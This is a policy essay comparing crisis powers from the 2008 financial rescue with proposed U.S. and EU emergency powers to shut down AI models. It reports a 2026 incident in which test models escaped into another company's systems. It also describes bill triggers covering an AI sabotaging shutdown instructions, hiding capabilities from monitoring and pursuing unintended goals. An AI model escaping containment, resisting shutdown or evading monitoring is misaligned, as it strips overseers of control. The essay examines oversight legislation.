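Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson jointly argued in 2018 that Congress had weakened the country's defenses by restricting Fed loans and the guarantees for bank debt and money market funds. Geithner makes this argument most fully in a 2019 essay. He accepts that stricter capital rules make a crisis less likely and that the new system handles milder trouble better. But he argues that regulators set capital requirements on the assumption that the government will step in during an extreme crisis, because a bank with enough capital to survive anything could hardly lend.

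He also thinks stronger powers would allow more failures. If officials can protect the rest of the system, they can let the weakest firms go bankrupt instead of having to save any firm whose failure might spread. Lehman's bankruptcy would have been much less dangerous if the Treasury had been able to put capital into the other investment banks the same day.

In *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*, Walker (2016) goes further than Geithner and concludes that the limits left the system much more vulnerable than before the crisis. The Fed lent quickly under the narrower rules in both 2020 and 2023, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong. But neither episode properly tested the lack of the missing powers, because Congress supplied money and guarantees within weeks in 2020, and no investment bank or insurer the size of AIG was about to collapse in either episode.

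Bernanke seems less troubled than Geithner by the loss of the Fed's power to lend to single firms such as Bear Stearns and AIG. He wrote that the Fed no longer needed this power once the resolution authority existed, and that Congress had "appropriately" removed it. Yellen and Jerome Powell, who later chaired the Fed, defended the powers that remained. The House passed bills to restrict them further in two successive Congresses, but neither became law. Yellen said such restrictions would "essentially repeal" what was left of the Fed's ability to act in a crisis.

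Their opponents thought Dodd-Frank had not gone far enough. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues that the Fed does not need emergency lending authority to conduct monetary policy, and that many of the 2010 limits only make the Fed follow Bagehot's rule of lending to solvent firms. This argument is less persuasive because no one can tell in a panic which firms are solvent.

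Critics on the left object that officials with wide powers answer to nobody. Ryan Cooper's article in The Week uses the Fed's dollar loans to foreign central banks as its main example. The Fed opened credit lines to 14 of them, some without limit, and they borrowed more than $10 trillion in total, or about $4.5 trillion after adjusting for the length of the loans. Congress did not vote on the loans, and Cooper says the public still doesn't know which two countries the Fed turned away.

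Cooper concedes that the credit lines prevented a currency crisis in Europe, so his example also shows what officials can do when they don't have to ask permission first. Secrecy also had a practical purpose, because lenders may flee a bank when they learn it has borrowed from the Fed. But much of Cooper's complaint is about disclosure, which Congress can improve without taking the power away. Under Dodd-Frank, the Fed has seven days from the start of a program to tell congressional committees who has borrowed, and it must publish the details a year after the program closes.

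Eric Posner, the law professor whom Geithner cites on lending to insolvent firms, also wants wider powers, but for a different reason. In a 2016 paper, *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need during a Financial Crisis*, he argues that the Fed's legal authority in 2008 was too weak for its job. Officials with too little authority either stand aside or stretch the law. It is better for Congress to state clearly what they may do, so that they can act lawfully and others can hold them to the limits.

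The Fed's loans to companies that it created itself support Posner's argument. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the restrictions in Section 13(3) were looser than they appeared, since the Fed could in effect buy assets through what was formally a loan. The Fed made such loans again in 2020, after Congress had tightened the law. Posner's argument is stronger than Geithner's request for more discretion because it doesn't depend on trusting the officials. But members of Congress may prefer vague wording. Before 2008 the government deliberately avoided saying which firms it would save, hoping that lenders would stay careful, and a clear law would have to address which firms could be saved.

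### Limits that let a power stand ready

Congress can grant emergency powers and still limit them. Gordon and Muller, for example, propose a $1 trillion fund, equal to about 2 percent of all the debt in American credit markets in 2009, that officials could use to put capital into financial firms. Large financial firms would pay in a quarter of it over 20 years, or about $12.5 billion a year, and would cover any losses afterward. Gordon and Muller hope that careful firms would then warn regulators about reckless ones. That may be optimistic, since each firm would pay only a small part of the cost of its rivals' mistakes.

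A high threshold for using a power restricts it to real emergencies. Section 13(3) requires "unusual and exigent circumstances," and declaring them can itself alarm lenders. Gordon and Muller regard this as a safeguard, because officials will not declare a financial emergency lightly, but that reluctance is also a reason they act late. Even if the fund had existed in the spring of 2008, when the Treasury expected a recovery, officials might not have been willing to declare the emergency required to use it.

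Requiring several approvals makes it harder for one official to misuse a power. Gordon and Muller would require the Treasury, the FDIC and more than a simple majority of the Fed's board to agree. They point out that presidents can often act alone in other emergencies, for example to block foreign financial transactions. The three agencies have different jobs and different political masters, so one may notice what another has missed. But in 2023 the Fed and FDIC boards both agreed unanimously to a rescue within two days. The case for it may have been clear, or nobody may have wanted the blame for refusing. Requiring several approvals probably protects better against a rash official than against a shared mistake.

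Expiry dates force officials to seek consent again. The Fed's 2015 rule, for example, ends new lending under each program after a year unless five governors and the Treasury secretary extend it. But an emergency can outlast the deadline. The Treasury got around HERA's 2009 deadline by signing an open-ended promise to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before that date, while the 2020 programs ended in the middle of a bad pandemic winter.

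Congress can also provide money in stages, as it did with TARP, whose last $350 billion would be released unless Congress objected. This gives members a say without making a rescue wait for a majority. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an official's decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto. An objection can embarrass an administration but is unlikely to stop it, because the president needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to sustain a veto if every member votes.

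The opposite arrangement requires Congress to vote in favor, but guarantees a quick vote. A bill the House passed in December 2009 would have given the FDIC a $150 billion fund for failing firms, with another $50 billion if the president certified an emergency and both chambers approved within six days. Gordon and Muller object that the president would have to frighten the country again to win the vote. They are probably right, but a deadline would at least have shortened the fifteen days of 2008, and the first $150 billion would have been available in the meantime.

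In 2020, the Fed and the Treasury used standing powers and a modest existing fund in the first days, and Congress decided on the large sums. A similar arrangement for bank capital in 2008 might have let Paulson support a few firms while he asked Congress for the rest. Congress would still have had to vote, but a refusal would have been less dangerous.

The latest changes concern what happens after officials use a power. In June 2025 Al Green, the Texas Democrat who had questioned Bernanke at the July 2008 hearing, introduced the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act* in the U.S. House. It would require the GAO to review each use of the 1991 exception within 60 days, and again 180 days later. The House passed it, and by July 2026 Congress had enacted related rules in a larger law, Public Law 119-101. That law widens the GAO's review and requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress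 on how it supervised the bank.

These rules leave the exception in place. A review cannot stop a rescue, but officials who know that auditors will arrive within weeks have a reason to write down why they acted. But the reviews cover only decisions to use the power. After the Fed declined to lend to Lehman, it could not produce any written analysis of the firm's collateral. A similar refusal today would not trigger a review under Green's bill.

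## Can governments obtain emergency powers over AI before a disaster?

The European Union passed a law granting such powers before any AI disaster had occurred. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, its executive body, has been able to take general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents, off the European market. The United States had no such law in early December 2026, although members of the House had drafted two detailed emergency powers and announced a third.

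The American proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train. In July 2026 OpenAI, one of these companies, disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and into another AI company's systems. Two days later, two members of the House introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down such models.

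### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives 2026) on July 23. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and cut off users. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

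Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu 2026), describes this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The trigger in the bill is different. The secretary must find that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside testing, and any of four events counts:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
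- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second event requires anyone to suffer harm, so the secretary would not have to wait for a disaster. But a forecast would not be enough. If a company's tests showed that its next model could disable a power grid, the secretary could not use this power to stop the release. Yet the definition of lost control is so broad that a shopping assistant could arguably meet it by offering discounts its operator never wanted. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

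A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

The power would cover a company only if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude a model released in March until the following January, however widely people used it. The July incident would probably also have fallen outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

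The draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which helps explain the mismatch. The sponsors had a text ready and introduced it when people were paying attention. The secretary would have to update some of the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law. That update could fix the revenue test but not the exemption for testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a much longer bill the same month. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," even if the model has not yet caused any harm. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more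 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step in an urgent case if they explained why in writing. The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. If both used all their time, the ruling would come on day 40, five days before the provisional order lapsed, and the secretary would have those five days to issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new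 findings.

Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether it was lawful. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

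The bill would also provide early warnings by having licensed private auditors assess the largest developers at least every six months. The auditors would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditing plan goes back to a June draft. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, that draft would have put a federal AI testing center in charge of the auditors and given the center $100 million a year.

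A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" applies only above this high threshold of harm. The criticism is partly right. If a model kept escaping but seemed unlikely to injure 50 people, the company would have to report the escapes, but the secretary could not stop the model. However, the threshold refers to harm that might happen, so the secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

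As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary, under which the bill would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reported late that month that no new bill text had followed, so the July version is still the only bill text for the emergency power.

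### Other proposals, and no floor vote

Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs 2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for companies. It does not specify which official would give the orders or which court would review them. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

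Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. The Senate blocked it in September, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). One senator can block a bill if its sponsor tries to pass it without a recorded vote, so a block does not by itself show that most senators were opposed. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee later released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

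Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November.

### The White House and the next Congress

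The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu 2026). Before the November elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and they lost both chambers. Asked about a series of technology outages that month, which officials concluded were not a cyberattack, Vice President JD Vance said "We don't see a crisis coming down," but that the government had to be prepared for everything. The administration does not object to every intervention, however, since it had restricted two AI models in June.

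Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their position should be stronger in 2027, because House Democrats will control the agenda and Lieu will hold their fourth-ranking post. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing and audits.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are also forming a House caucus on AI safety. It adds that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint House-Senate committee like the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. None of these plans would prevent a veto, which Congress can override only with many Republican votes. It helps that all three House proposals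 have sponsors from both parties.

### How the European powers work

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The Commission can run its own tests on the model if the documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk (roughly, one that could do large-scale harm across the EU). It can ask for access to the source code for these tests.

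The Commission can then require the company to obey the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests," but a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and can make any commitments the company offers binding. Companies normally get at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can skip this step if the case is too urgent.

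| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | An incident outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk |
| Models still in development | Outside the power | Covered | Mostly outside the power |
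| Length of an order | No set limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No set limit |
| Largest penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's powers have two large gaps. The Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so it might not cover an incident like the one in July. And the Commission controls only the European market, so a model it withdrew there could keep running in the United States.

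Europe got these powers without declaring an emergency. Lawmakers included the power to withdraw a model in the AI Act, a long law on product safety, much as Congress widened the Fed's lending powers in a 1991 banking bill. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the enforcement powers over general-purpose models began more than two years later. Because the process took five years, this route works only if governments start well before they need the powers.

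### Could officials stretch existing American law?

US officials have already obtained emergency powers over AI once before a disaster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

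The controls therefore worked as a shutdown order largely because the company could not verify its users' nationality. Otherwise, it might have kept serving Americans. Other laws are no better suited to an AI emergency.

| Law | What officials might try | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Barring foreigners from using a model | They do not clearly reach Americans using a model at home |
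| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests | The threat must come at least in large part from abroad |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Directing computing power to government work | Congress wrote it to get goods produced, not to stop a product |
| Communications Act (1934) | Closing the communication lines a data center depends on | The president must first proclaim a war or the threat of one |

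Courts might also object. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. In 2022 it held that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and halting a leading AI company's business could well be such a decision. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists to force the whole industry to slow down.

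The FRONTIER Act would settle some of these doubts by making its emergency section the only means by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would know the rules, and officials could not avoid the hearings by calling an order an export control. But officials facing an unforeseen danger might have less room to improvise than they have now. A similar clause would have forbidden the Treasury's improvised guarantee of money market funds in September 2008.

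### The conditions that mattered in 2008

In July 2008 Congress used HERA to give the Treasury the power to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the proposed power to wind down investment banks was discussed only in speeches and a hearing. The two requests differed in several ways that are also relevant to AI.

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, July 2008 | Investment banks, July 2008 | AI in the United States, December 2026 |
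|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm short of catastrophe | Collapsing share prices | Bear Stearns, four months earlier | The July incident |
| A drafted text | Yes | None that Frank had seen | Yes, in two House bills |
| Could the request do damage? | Yes, but officials limited the risk | Yes | Probably very little |
| Others wanted the bill for their own reasons | Yes, for housing aid | Hardly | Perhaps, for a single national rulebook |
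| Officials willing to ask | Yes | Without urgency | Mainly members of Congress |

The biggest difference from 2008 is that a failed request for emergency powers over AI would do less damage. A Treasury secretary whose request for rescue money failed might have started a run, whereas asking for the power to shut down an AI model does not make the model more dangerous. Investors might sell shares, and a developer might hurry a release to beat the new law, but the danger after a refusal would be about the same as before. Officials would have to be careful not to reveal specific weaknesses to attackers, so they could describe those in private briefings.

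An administration that wanted such powers could therefore ask for them publicly, be refused, and ask again. It would not have Paulson's best excuse for not asking publicly.

The July incident prompted a bill within days, but more than four months later none has passed. The victim was a company, and few voters lost anything. Before the crash of 2008, House Republicans likewise seemed to respond more to their own voters' mortgage defaults than to trouble on Wall Street. Public opinion is more helpful now. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, whereas most voters hated the bank rescue. But people who favor guardrails in general may feel differently about an order that turns off a tool they use at work.

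Having a bill ready matters most after a shock. If a worse incident happened during the winter, leaders could bring one of the House bills to a vote within days. It would probably pass with its present flaws, including a revenue test that might leave out the newest models. Congress had the same problem with the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which it wrote in two weeks.

HERA passed partly because Democrats wanted the housing aid that came with it. The nearest equivalent for AI is relief from conflicting state laws, which many companies want. The first version of the FRONTIER Act offered them some relief in return for audits and an emergency power. The November revision would leave stricter state laws in force, so companies would gain less. The change may win over Democrats such as Lieu, who has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. But the bill could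 lose the support of Republicans who want uniform rules.

The roles of Congress and the executive have also partly reversed. In July 2008 members such as Kanjorski had to press Paulson to say what powers he needed. In 2026 members of both parties have drafted powers for two cabinet secretaries, while the administration has mostly stressed the cost of regulation. A power also does little if its holder is reluctant to use it, as the Fed was with Lehman. Under the FRONTIER Act an auditor's warning would at least leave a written record. But the secretary would not have to answer it, and the required reports to Congress cover orders the secretary issues, not decisions against issuing one.

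### How AI differs from a bank panic

In 2008, members of Congress could judge the danger from share prices and borrowing costs, which were imperfect guides but gave everyone the same numbers to argue about. No market price measures the danger from an AI model, and a developer's value may even rise as its models become more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. Congress would have to rely on incident reports and audits, much of which would stay confidential under both House bills. This is a good reason to require reporting early, whatever members think of shutdown orders.

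A shutdown power would restrain companies, whereas the 2008 rescue paid them. Members of Congress would not have to defend a $700 billion bailout, and the power would create little moral hazard. But banks had reason to lobby for their rescue, and House members who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for it. AI companies have more reason to resist a shutdown power. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it."

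The industry is not united against regulation, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he will argue for strong guardrails, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Neither promise means that he would support letting a cabinet secretary turn off his company's models.

Speed may be the most important difference. Congress took fifteen days to pass EESA and seventeen to pass HERA, and Britain's Parliament took three to pass its takeover law. Those delays were costly, but the financial system survived them. If the harm from an AI system doubled every day (an invented rate), it would be almost 33,000 times as large after fifteen days. The Kill Switch Act would give companies fifteen days just to report an incident, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours.

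Some harm would also be irreversible. In October, the Treasury could still put capital into a damaged bank that it had failed to help in April. But if someone copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, an order to the original developer does not stop the copies from running. A company also cannot obey a shutdown order if it never built the means to do so. The technical part of the Kill Switch Act therefore has to come before the emergency, even if Congress prefers to grant the legal power later.

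### The case against broad powers

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate about kill switches shows how little some participants know about the technology. According to Giella, he told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers on their own and resist being switched off, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. That leaves open whether Congress should act before AI systems can do this. But he is right that a poorly informed official would often use a shutdown power badly.

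A mistaken order could do a lot of damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses would suddenly lose systems they depend on. In June, for example, an export control order aimed at foreigners cut off every user. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

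Officials could also abuse the power, for example by threatening a company that had criticized the president or by favoring its competitor. The House bills guard against this less well than American banking law does. The depositor rescue of 2023 needed the agreement of two boards and the Treasury secretary. Under either AI bill, one cabinet secretary, whom the president can fire, could give the order after consulting others. Requiring a second agency to agree within a day or two would add little delay.

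Companies would supply much of the evidence for stopping their own models. A developer that looks hard for dangerous behavior will find more of it, and so risks an order that a careless competitor avoids. Penalties for failing to report a problem help only when the company knows about it. Outside auditors with full access would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems, so the power to stop a model probably works better if developers must also let others inspect it.

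These objections count most against long orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down a major model costs its users and owner $200 million a day, and that an order would certainly prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. A seven-day order would cost $1.4 billion, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 2.8 percent. A 45-day order would cost $9 billion, so the chance would have to be above 18 percent. Officials will usually have little evidence early in an emergency, which is a reason to let them act quickly for a week and then make them justify the order to someone outside their department. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act quickly, but the company may have to wait as long as 45 days before a court can examine the secretary's reasons.
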